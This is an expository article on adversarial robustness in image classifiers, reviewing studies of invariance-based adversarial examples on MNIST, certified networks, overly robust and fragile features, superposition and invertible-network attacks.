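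These regions depend on where the data lie, not on how people would label the points in between. Suppose the two-number task has only two data points, (0.2, 0), which is positive, and (−0.2, 4), which is negative. The classifier gives every other input the label of the nearer point.

| Input | Distance to (0.2, 0) | Distance to (−0.2, 4) | Classifier's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
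| (−0.1, 0) | 0.30 | 4.00 | positive | negative |
| (0.2, 5) | 5.00 | 1.08 | negative | positive |

The classifier classifies both data points correctly and is as robust as the method allows, but relative to (0.2, 0), it makes an invariance error on the first altered input and a sensitivity error on the second.

### Are the classes far enough apart already?

The best objection to the argument is that commonly used radii may be well below ε*(x), and radii that small don't force an invariance error. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) measures how far apart images of different classes are in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes). For each training and test image, the paper finds the training image with a different label that is nearest in ℓ∞ distance.

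| Dataset | Radius ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The MNIST radius is smaller than the usual 0.3, but 0.737 is also more than twice 0.3.

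Yang and colleagues prove that if points of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class with the nearest point is correct and constant within r of every point, which gives it perfect robust accuracy. For example, a CIFAR-10 frog is at least 0.212 from every training image of another class, so altering it by at most 0.031 still leaves it at least 0.181 from those images. To check that real networks could represent such a classifier, they trained some with access to the test images. The CIFAR-10 network kept 99.99% accuracy under attack, whereas their best network trained without the test images kept about 52%. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, not from the task itself.

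This is good evidence that low robust accuracy on these datasets is not due to images of different classes being too close together, but it does not show that training could close the gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learner can reach 100% ordinary accuracy, and argues that the robust classifier's existence does not mean it can be learned from the available data.

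The measurements have a more basic limitation as an answer to Tramèr and colleagues. They give the distance from each image to the nearest *dataset* image of another class, while ε*(x) is the distance to the nearest *possible* one. Because the dataset contains only a few of the possible images, the measured distance is an upper bound on ε*(x), but the argument would need a lower bound. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) makes the related point that checking separation shows only whether a sample from another class lies within the radius.

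The two-number task shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the dataset contains only (0.2, 0) and (−5, 0). The classes are 5.2 apart, and the nearest-point classifier has perfect robust accuracy at a radius of 1. Yet ε* at (0.2, 0) is still 0.2, and this classifier, whose existence the theorem guarantees, is too invariant because it labels (−0.1, 0) "positive".

Another experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that the separation between classes depends little on what the labels mean. When they assigned labels at random, the average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.476, compared with 0.479 for the real labels. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference among thousands of colour values, so almost any two photographs are far apart.

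The smallest distances shrank from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10, which shows that the closest pairs tend to share a real label. But both distances, and the corresponding distances from test images, are still more than twice the radii in the table. By the same theorem, a classifier could achieve perfect robust accuracy on these images even with meaningless labels.

Yang and colleagues wrote that their measurements concern the actual data, not the underlying distribution, and that standard datasets are "quite clean", with few dogs that look like cats. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) estimates the uncertainty in the labels themselves and reaches a much less favourable conclusion, that the unavoidable robust error on CIFAR-10 is at least 25%, even at a radius of 2/255. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since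 Bartoldson and colleagues' network kept 74% accuracy under attack at four times that radius. However, a stronger attack could lower their figure.

Neither approach tests what people see in the altered images. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an informal test with two photographs, one of a house and one of the sea, that an attack had altered within its permitted bound. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience classified the house as a road and the sea as a mountain, as the model did. With only two photographs and a limited choice of answers, this is weak evidence about photographs in general. The evidence is stronger for handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues found that changes of 0.3 per pixel, less than half the distance between the closest MNIST training images of different classes, made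 people read some digits differently.

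## The handwritten-digit experiments

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether people would read every image within 0.3 of a handwritten 4 as a 4, which cannot be determined from the distances between dataset images. They altered MNIST test digits within fixed limits, asked people which digits they saw, and compared the answers with those of an undefended classifier and several defended ones. Their study extends a smaller one in the 2019 workshop paper by Jacobsen and colleagues.

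### Why MNIST

Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledged that MNIST is usually a poor dataset for studying adversarial examples. Most of its pixels are close to black or white and its classes are well separated, so a defence that works on MNIST may fail on photographs. But MNIST suited their purpose because it was the one image task on which researchers had reached strong norm-bounded robustness, so if such robustness were ever sufficient, it should be sufficient there.

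They wrote that MNIST was the only dataset on which anyone considered robustness even remotely close to being solved. They cited *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) for this view, but that paper had concluded that robustness on MNIST was "far from being solved". The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues resisted most ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, but ℓ0 and ℓ2 changes as small as those that fool an undefended network could still fool it. Schott and colleagues would have called the task solved only if a model reached 99% accuracy and the images that fooled it also looked ambiguous to people.

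The experiment doesn't depend on who was right about this. It needs classifiers whose answers reliably stay the same within some norm ball around an image, and several existed for MNIST. It also needs images that a program can usefully compare pixel by pixel, which is easier with white strokes on a black background than with photographs.

### Building the altered digits

The automated attack starts from a test digit x with label y and looks for a nearby image that people would read as a different digit:

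1. Collect the training images whose label is not y.
2. Make transformed copies of them, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 of the image's 28 pixels, sheared by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%.
3. Find the copy that is closest to x under the chosen norm.
4. Change x towards that copy, keeping only the part of the difference that changes the digit.

The transformations align the digits, because two similar digits can differ greatly pixel by pixel if one is slightly to the left of the other. Once they are aligned, most of the ink overlaps, and much of the remaining difference is what distinguishes one digit from the other. The method assumes that a small rotation or shift is less likely than the final alteration to change which digit people read.

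The ℓ0 version is meant to change as few pixels as possible. In one example from Jacobsen and colleagues, the original digit is an 8 and the closest transformed copy is a 3. The program marks every pixel that differs by more than 0.5 between the two images and groups these pixels into clusters. This example has three clusters, but only one matters for turning the 8 into a 3. The other two just make the digit look more like that particular training image.

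To find out which clusters matter, the program applies every subset of them, so three clusters give eight candidates. A generative network, which has learned what each digit typically looks like, then estimates how plausible each candidate is as an example of its class. This step halved the number of changed pixels on average, leaving a mean of 25.9 changed pixels out of 784, or about 3%.

The ℓ∞ version is simpler. Each pixel moves towards its value in the transformed copy t until it either reaches that value or has changed by ε:

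x* = x + clip(t − x, −ε, ε),

where "clip" cuts off any change larger than ε. The program also restricts the search to pairs of digits that had given convincing results, so that it turns a 1 only into a 7 or a 4.

If a new stroke crosses a black background, its pixels can brighten only from 0 to ε. An unwanted white stroke can fade only from 1 to 1 − ε. The images at 0.3 and 0.4 therefore look quite different:

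| Radius ε | Brightness of new strokes | Brightness of unwanted strokes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Raising the radius from 0.3 to 0.4 halves the difference in brightness between the strokes that should disappear and those that should replace them.

Tramèr and colleagues also made a set by hand. One of them edited 50 randomly chosen test digits in a pixel editor that enforced the norm limit, making whatever changes seemed to turn each one into a different digit.

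Both the program and the person altered digits without using a classifier, so the same altered digit can be an invariance adversarial example for one classifier and not for another.

### What people saw

Forty judges each classified 100 images, half of them unmodified digits and half altered ones. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the judges who saw the image chose the same new digit. For 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, every judge who saw the image gave the correct label, and more than 90% did so for the other two.

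| Images | Limit on the change | Share whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | none made | 0% |
| Automated, ℓ0 | as few pixels as possible | 55% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ | 0.3 per pixel | 21% |
| Automated, ℓ∞ | 0.4 per pixel | 37% |
| Hand-made, ℓ∞ | 0.4 per pixel | 88% |

The program's success rates understate how many digits a small change can turn into another digit, because the program may miss changes that would work. At a radius of 0.4, it succeeded on 37% of its digits, while the human editor, working under the same limit, succeeded on 88%. The true share at 0.3 could also be well above the program's 21%.

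The 55% and 21% figures may not follow the 70% rule. For the ℓ0 images, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 changed labels, 34 unchanged and 18 without a consensus, which add up to 107 instead of 100. The 2019 text gives 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100, but the table beside it still gives 55%. For the ℓ∞ images at 0.3, the 2019 text reports 14 changed labels, while the table gives 21%.

The difference is seven images in both cases. The higher figures probably include images for which the most common answer was a new digit but fewer than 70% of the judges chose it. Jacobsen and colleagues used the most common answer when they selected images for testing classifiers. If at least 70% of the judges had to choose the new digit, the rates would be 48% and 14%.

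Each image also received few judgements. Forty people each judged 50 altered images, making 2,000 judgements. If these were spread evenly over the roughly 350 altered images in the later study, each image would have received fewer than six, so a single judge could often decide whether an image met the threshold. This matters most for the ambiguous images at 0.3, and much less for the hand-made images, where 44 out of 50 met the threshold.

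### How often classifiers agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues then took the altered images that people read as a new digit and gave them to six classifiers, all of which were 99% accurate on unmodified digits. They counted how often each classifier also gave the new label.

Schott and colleagues built one of the defended classifiers, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS). It learns a separate generative model for each digit, then chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the image. Binary ABS does the same after turning every pixel black or white at a threshold of 0.5. Another classifier used a sparse Fourier transform to resist ℓ0 changes, representing each image by a few wave patterns. The last two were adversarially trained, one under ℓ∞ at radius 0.3 and one under ℓ2 at radius 2.

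| Classifier | Agreement on ℓ0 images | Agreement on ℓ∞ images at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 56%* | 0% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier | 38% | 19%* |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 27%* | 5%* |

An asterisk marks a change that the defence was not meant to resist. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, the undefended classifier agreed with people on 51% of the images, while the defended ones agreed on 8% to 27%.

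The undefended classifier agreed with people most often in every comparison. It still misclassified about two thirds of the ℓ∞ images at 0.3, so ordinary training also produces a good deal of excessive invariance.

Binary ABS scores 0% largely because its threshold removes most changes of up to 0.3, as in the thresholding classifier described earlier.

Several of these percentages are based on very few images. The ℓ0 column covers about 55 images and the ℓ∞ column about 21, so in the ℓ∞ column 33% is seven images and 5% is one. With so few images, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 55% for the undefended classifier's score, and from 0% to about 15% for a score of zero. The gap between the undefended classifier and the ℓ∞-trained one is therefore probably real, but the ranking among the defended classifiers is not reliable.

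The comparison also depends on which undefended classifier is used as the baseline. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues reported that theirs agreed with people on only 54% of the ℓ0 images and none of the ℓ∞ images, compared with 80% and 33% in 2020. ABS and the ℓ∞-trained network did slightly better than the 2019 baseline on the ℓ0 images, and no defended classifier did worse than it on the ℓ∞ images. The claim that defences increase this vulnerability therefore rests mainly on the 2020 figures, since the 2019 figures gave it only mixed support.

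An independent test supports the later baseline. Tramèr and colleagues released their code and altered images. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tested their own networks on 100 of these images. Their ordinary network agreed with the human labels on 80.0% of them. After adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, agreement fell to 57.9%. Accuracy on unmodified digits fell only from 99.9% to 96.2%, so a general loss of accuracy cannot explain most of the drop.

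The test replicates the result with new networks but not with new images. There is also some doubt about which images it used, because Rauter and colleagues describe all 100 as hand-made, while Tramèr and colleagues report results for 50 hand-made ones. Rauter and colleagues did generate 500 images with the automated attack and ask ten people to classify them. They concluded that the attack does not reliably produce the intended digit, which fits its low success rate in the original study.

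### Whether defended classifiers are less like people overall

This comparison includes only images that people read differently after the change, so a classifier that keeps its old answer is always wrong. The results don't measure performance on nuisance changes, where undefended classifiers do much worse than adversarially trained ones. Rauter and colleagues' ordinary network had 0% accuracy under a sensitivity attack at radius 0.3, while the adversarially trained one had 88.9%.

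In a different kind of test, defended classifiers matched human judgments more closely. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) used models trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to generate images on which two classifiers confidently disagreed. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that people tended to agree with the adversarially trained classifier when the other one was undefended. This is compatible with the digit results. An undefended classifier is easy to push towards almost any answer, so a search for disagreements will often exploit its excessive sensitivity.

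When both classifiers were adversarially trained, people often could not recognise the images. Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by using an image generator to make 1,008 more natural pictures, each of which led two robust ImageNet classifiers to choose different classes. They then asked 60 people which of the two classes fitted better. Each of the four classifiers matched a participant's answer between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched it at least 85% of the time.

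The two classifiers' agreement with people averages one half by design, because exactly one of them agrees with whichever class a person chooses. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to create the pictures, provide a fairer measure. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so robust classifiers still categorise pictures differently from people. These figures do not show that adversarial training caused the difference, because they do not compare robust classifiers with undefended ones. The pictures also did not have to stay within a small distance of an original.

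### Training at larger radii

The six classifiers in the digit experiment differ in many ways besides robustness. To isolate the effect of the radius, Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained a series of networks under ℓ∞ at radii from 0 to 0.4. They trained a second series under the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of the pixel changes, as a practical substitute for ℓ0. They tested the first series on the ℓ∞ images and the second on the ℓ0 images.

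Networks trained at larger radii were more robust to sensitivity attacks under the same norm, but their labels for the altered digits matched people's less often. This is better evidence about the effect of robust training than the comparison of six unrelated models, because here the researchers varied the radius.

Agreement was already falling at small training radii. The two-case argument about norm balls does not predict this, because a network trained at radius 0.1 can still change its answer when a pixel changes by 0.3. But the networks in the experiment became less responsive to changes well beyond their training radius. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to overly robust features, which predict the labels in the dataset and survive large perturbations but do not determine the correct label.

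### A certified network that is provably wrong

A certified network is a stricter test than an adversarially trained one because its score does not depend on which attacks researchers have tried. Tramèr and colleagues used a network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) that had the best certified results on MNIST at the time.

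The method builds on interval bound propagation, which is fast but doesn't account for units changing together. Suppose two units both output the value of the same pixel, which lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The difference between them is always 0, but subtracting one range from the other gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such loose bounds make training unstable, especially at the beginning.

Zhang and colleagues added a second calculation that starts from the difference between two final scores and works backwards to the pixels. It replaces each non-linear unit with straight lines that lie above and below its true output. Take a unit that outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and suppose that z lies between −1 and 3. Its output never exceeds

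0.75z + 0.75,

which is exact at both ends of the range. Straight-line formulas can be added and subtracted, so a pixel that affects two units equally can cancel out. On MNIST, the training starts with these tighter bounds and gradually shifts to the simpler ranges, which also supply the final certificates.

Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracies between 87.3% and 87.9% for three versions of their largest MNIST network trained at a radius of 0.4. Accuracy under a 200-step attack was only two to three percentage points higher, which left little uncertainty about the networks' robustness in this sense.

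Tramèr and colleagues tested the network, which they describe as having 87% certified accuracy, on their altered digits:

| Images, ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | People read a new digit | Network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 automated | 37% | 63% |
| 50 hand-made | 88% | 12% |

The network gave the original test label to 96 of the 100 automated images, which is consistent with the certified lower bound of 87%. But people no longer agreed with that label for 37 of the images. Since the network gave a different label to only four, it kept the original label on at least 33 of those 37.

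The 63% figure includes images that people still read as the original digit, which the comparison of six classifiers excludes. This is why the figure is so much higher than the scores for other defended models. Tramèr and colleagues give it as 60% in their introduction and 63% in their results. The results figure is better to use because it appears with the other details of the test, but the difference does not affect the conclusion.

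The network's label matched people's on six of the 50 hand-made images, or 12%. The number of hand-made images that did not meet the threshold for a changed label was also six, as one would expect if the network's label never changed. With only 50 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 24%, but even its upper end is far below 87%.

The proof is still correct because it concerns only the network's label. The judges' answers show that the separate assumption that the original label stays correct throughout the ball is false for most of the hand-edited digits. If a certificate covers one of those digits, it proves that the network mislabels the altered image. This conclusion could be overturned only by disputing what the altered image shows, not by a better attack or a closer analysis of the network.

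If the hand-edited digits are representative, people would read 88% of test digits differently after some change within the radius, and the network has certificates for 87%. At least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75% of test digits must then be in both groups, and the network is provably wrong somewhere within that radius of each one.

In their conference slides, Tramèr and colleagues roughly estimate that the highest possible "real" robust accuracy on MNIST is about 80% at a radius of 0.3 and 10% at 0.4. A classifier identical to the oracle would get about these scores on the usual measure, so a network with 87% certified accuracy at 0.4 scores far above a perfect classifier.

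The estimate for 0.3 comes from the automated attack, so the real maximum may be lower than 80%. Melis and colleagues exceeded even 80% in 2026, when they certified 94.0% of MNIST test digits at that radius. If small changes alter the correct label for 21% of digits, the certificates for at least 15% of the test set guarantee an error somewhere in the ball. Under the stricter count of 14%, the minimum is 8%.

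## How a dataset rewards robustness to the wrong features

The certified MNIST network kept its original answer on most of the altered digits that people read differently. Yet it is certified to label at least 87% of the test set correctly, by the dataset's own labels. This is surprising because telling an ordinary 4 from a 9 would seem to require noticing such changes. Tramèr and colleagues ask separately how such a network can fit its training data and why it then does well on unseen test digits.

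### Fitting the training data

Suppose a network trains at a radius ε larger than ε*, the distance to the nearest input with a different correct label. The ball of radius ε around each training point then contains inputs that the network will get wrong, but this hurts its training score only if such inputs are in the training set. To exclude that case, Tramèr and colleagues require that no two training points with different labels lie within ε of each other. A perfect fit requires these points to be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the balls around them overlap.

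Yang and colleagues found that MNIST training digits from different classes are at least 0.737 apart. The separation must be more than twice the perturbation radius, so 0.737 is enough for a radius of 0.3. It is too small for a radius of 0.4, at which a network cannot fit the closest pairs perfectly. These pairs have little effect on overall accuracy, since a network that Tramèr and colleagues trained at 0.4 still had 90% accuracy under attack at that radius.

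MNIST lacks the digits that would expose the error because of how it was made. Its images are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Even an infinitely large dataset prepared in the same way might not include a 4 with one stroke faded to 0.6 and another drawn in at 0.4.

To do well on new images, the network needs a feature that predicts their labels and that the attacker cannot reverse. Separation between images does not explain the test scores by itself. CIFAR-10 images are far enough apart for a network to fit even random labels robustly, but that network would do no better than chance on new images.

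### Counting bright pixels

Tramèr and colleagues give the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as their example of an overly robust feature. They describe this count as fairly predictive of the digit 8 in MNIST, though they give no figure, and presume it has very little predictive value for handwriting in general. A thick pen, for instance, raises the count for any digit.

As with the thresholding classifier, changes of up to 0.4 leave nearly every pixel on the same side of 0.5, so an attacker can redraw much of the digit in shades of grey without changing the count.

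### A task with one true feature

Tramèr and colleagues then construct a classification task in which they can prove what such features do. Each input has d + 2 features, which depend on a hidden value z that is equally likely to be +1 or −1:

- x₁ = z/2.
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- x₃, …, x_{d+2} are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

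The oracle labels each input by the sign of x₁, so no ℓ∞ change smaller than 1/2 can alter the label. k measures how varied the inputs are. In the real world k might be 100, so x₂ would match z only 50.5% of the time and be nearly useless.

People who build a dataset tend to discard odd inputs and standardise the rest. In the model, this cleaning reduces k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches z 95.5% of the time, so cleaning turns an almost irrelevant feature into a good predictor without changing what determines the correct label. The model also includes a small share δ of recorded labels that are wrong.

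In Lemma 6, which covers ordinary training, the most accurate classifier on the cleaned data agrees with the oracle with probability at least 1 − δ, but input changes with ℓ∞ size proportional to 1/√d can reduce this agreement to 0%.

The proof relies on the many weak features. The best classifier adds up the evidence from all the features and gives each weak one a weight of roughly 1/√d. If an attacker shifts all d of them by c/√d, the total moves by about

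d × (1/√d) × (c/√d) = c,

however large d is. A large enough c outweighs the evidence from x₁ and x₂. With d = 10,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a shift of 0.1 per feature reverses nearly every answer, while the oracle's label cannot change until x₁ moves by 0.5.

For this proof to work, the definition needs a small change so that x₂ and the weak features match the recorded label, including its mistakes. As written, they depend on z, which x₁ already reveals, so they add no information and the best classifier would use x₁ alone.

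By Lemma 7, the classifier f(x) = sign(x₂) has accuracy above 1 − α/2 on the cleaned data, even against an attacker who may change every feature by up to 0.99. Under the same attack, it agrees with the oracle 0% of the time.

Since x₂ is always +1 or −1, a change of less than 1 cannot reverse its sign, and with α = 0.1 the classifier keeps its accuracy of about 95%. But x₁ is 1/2 away from zero, so a smaller change can reverse its sign. For example, the oracle and the classifier both label an input with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1 "positive". Lowering x₁ by 0.6 gives −0.1, which changes the correct label to "negative" while the classifier's label stays "positive". The attacker can cause this kind of error on every input where the oracle and the classifier agree.

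The usual measure of robustness therefore ranks classifiers in the wrong order at large radii. The figures below again use d = 10,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, and the repaired definition.

| What the classifier reads | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.6 | Agreement with the oracle under attack at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, the true feature | 99% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
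| x₂, the overly robust feature | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Average of the weak features | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a radius of 0.6 the perfect classifier scores zero, as in the parity example.

An experiment with photographs confirms that an irrelevant feature can raise robust accuracy. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, gave most CIFAR-10 images in five classes a slight red tint and most images in the other five a slight green one. Networks trained on data where the tint more reliably indicated the group of classes were more accurate on test images tinted in the same way, and this advantage was up to four times as large under attack as on unattacked images.

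### Fragile features as the mirror image

The weak features in Lemma 6 come from an earlier explanation of why classifiers are too sensitive. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that ordinary datasets contain patterns that predict the label well, even though a tiny change can reverse them. People do not notice these patterns, but training for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them.

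They define a feature as any function g that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

useful: average of y·g(x) > 0

robustly useful: average of [min over allowed Δ of y·g(x + Δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly so.

To test whether such features really help on new images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

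1. Take a CIFAR-10 image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Make a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network classifies the image as a cat.
3. Record the label as "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

When the researchers chose the new classes at random, the network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. In a harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so that all dogs were labelled "cat". A network that relied on what a person could see in the training images would then have given wrong answers on the test, yet this one still scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. The small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in photographs of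 real cats.

Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate on the original test set and fairly robust to attack.

Fragile and overly robust features both predict the recorded labels without determining the correct one. Fragile features cause sensitivity errors because they change when the correct label does not, while overly robust features cause invariance errors because they stay the same when the correct label changes. Adversarial training removes a network's reliance on fragile features, but it selects features by how well they survive perturbation, not by whether they determine the correct label.

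This goes wrong because the definitions above depend only on the recorded label and the allowed changes, not on the oracle. In the task with one true feature, suppose the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.6. The worst change lowers the average for x₁ to 0.49 − 0.6 = −0.11 and the average for x₂ to 0.91 − 0.6 = 0.31. Under these definitions, x₁ is "non-robust" even though it determines the correct label, and x₂ is "robustly useful" even though it is irrelevant.

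Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this overlap in real images. In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, they used an image generator to make small changes that altered an image's true class. Robustly trained models did very poorly on the altered images. They conclude that non-robust features overlap considerably with meaningful ones, contrary to the common view that people cannot interpret non-robust features.

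Fragile features do not account for every sensitivity error. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that other causes were possible. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that exploit blind spots in one particular network and do not directly use predictive features of the data.

### Superposition as a rival explanation

A newer explanation attributes sensitivity to superposition inside the network, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents 100 features, their directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is usually harmless because few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it add up. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1,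 raising each of them by 0.2 raises the target by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks become vulnerable to attack through superposition, which means representing more features than they have dimensions. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks that represented more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In a larger image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not manipulate it, so they could not determine how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

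In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task in which they could recompute the correct class after every change to the input. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because every change that altered the prediction also altered the correct class. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features.

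On this account, a feature's fragility depends on how a network encodes it, whereas Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the data. Gorton and Lewis therefore reinterpret the mislabelled-image experiment as showing that the adversarial changes teach the new network interfering combinations of useful features. Stevinson and colleagues regard their account as a complement to that of Ilyas and colleagues, since they show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not that it is necessary.

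Neither paper tests for excessive invariance. Interference explains how irrelevant features can affect an answer, but not why a relevant feature has no effect. The classifier sign(x₂) uses a single feature, so it has no superposition, yet its output does not depend on the only feature that matters. Removing superposition would therefore not prevent invariance errors.

Adversarial training might indirectly make a network stop representing features that determine the correct label, by reducing how many features it represents overall. The reduced packing in Gorton and Lewis's small networks is compatible with this, but they did not check which features the networks had stopped responding to.

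### Does training have to find the wrong feature?

Lemma 7 proves that a classifier can ignore the true feature and still have high robust accuracy. It does not describe any training procedure, so it does not prove that training will produce such a classifier.

In the same task, when the radius is between 1/2 and 1, the attacker can move x₁ to zero whatever the label is, and shift the weak features until they have the same distribution for both labels. Only x₂ then carries information about the label, so no classifier can have a higher robust accuracy than sign(x₂). Training that fully minimised the robust error would therefore have to rely on x₂.

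Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved a result of this kind for the task on which Tramèr and colleagues based theirs. The task has one strong feature, which matches the label with probability p, and many weak ones. For a simple linear classifier, minimising the ordinary loss gives over 99% accuracy but less than 1% under attack. Minimising the adversarial loss gives an accuracy of p, with or without an attack, at any radius below 1. In this simple case, robust training finds the feature that survives the attack, but the proof holds whether or not people use that feature.

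In the model, training at a radius below 1/2 does not favor x₂, because x₁ also survives every allowed change and is more accurate. This does not fit the digit experiments, in which networks trained at small radii already matched human labels less often. A network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to invariance attacks of 0.3 or more. It was not robust at 0.3 in the usual sense, since a sensitivity attack of that size cut its accuracy to 6%. A variant of the model in which x₁ is hard to learn might explain the discrepancy. Tramèr and colleagues mention this variant but do not develop it.

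The choice of norm also matters. Moayeri and colleagues analysed linear regression with "core" features, which determine the output, and "spurious" ones, which are only correlated with it. Adversarial training under ℓ1 or ℓ2 increased reliance on the spurious features, because the attacker must divide a single budget among all the features the model uses. Under ℓ∞ the attacker can change every feature by the full budget, so reliance increased only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. The task of Tramèr and colleagues meets this condition, since x₂ is twice as large as x₁.

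ImageNet networks showed a similar difference. Moayeri and colleagues tested them on ImageNet-9, a dataset that includes photographs of objects placed on new backgrounds. They measured how much accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. Nine of the ten networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations lost more accuracy than an ordinarily trained network, but only five of the ten trained against ℓ∞ perturbations did.

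Robust training can reduce or increase reliance on a spurious feature, depending on the data. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied linear classifiers on artificial data with one true and one spurious feature. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations often reduced reliance on the spurious feature when it was only moderately correlated with the label. The same happened when the correlation was very strong, if the true feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. Reliance increased when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature made the classes easier to separate.

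## What hidden layers ignore

A classifier's final answer shows only part of what the classifier ignores. Each hidden layer turns the image into a list of numbers, called a code, and the later layers receive nothing else. If two different images produce the same code, no later layer can distinguish them. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen and colleagues looked for such pairs in networks with no defence against adversarial examples. They could replace the content of almost any image without changing the class scores.

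### Combining the codes of two images

Most networks discard information at many layers, so it is hard to work out what has gone. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built an invertible network, F, which has as many outputs as inputs and loses nothing. Running it backwards on a final code recovers the exact image. For an image of d numbers and a task with C classes, the final code has two parts:

- z_s, the first C numbers, which are the scores for the classes. The highest score determines the answer.
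- z_n, the other d − C numbers, which have no effect on the answer.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so for such an image more than 99% of the code would be in z_n.

The attack takes three steps:

1. Run image A through the network and keep its z_s.
2. Run image B through the network and keep its z_n.
3. Join the two parts and run the network backwards: x* = F⁻¹(z_s of A, z_n of B).

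The new image looks like B, sometimes with coloured artefacts, but the network gives it exactly the same scores as A for all 1,000 classes. If A shows a dog and B a bird, the new image looks like a bird, but the network classifies it as a dog with the same confidence as A.

The invertible network behaved this way even though it was about as accurate as standard image networks. Its top prediction was wrong on 29.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 28.7% for VGG19, 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50.

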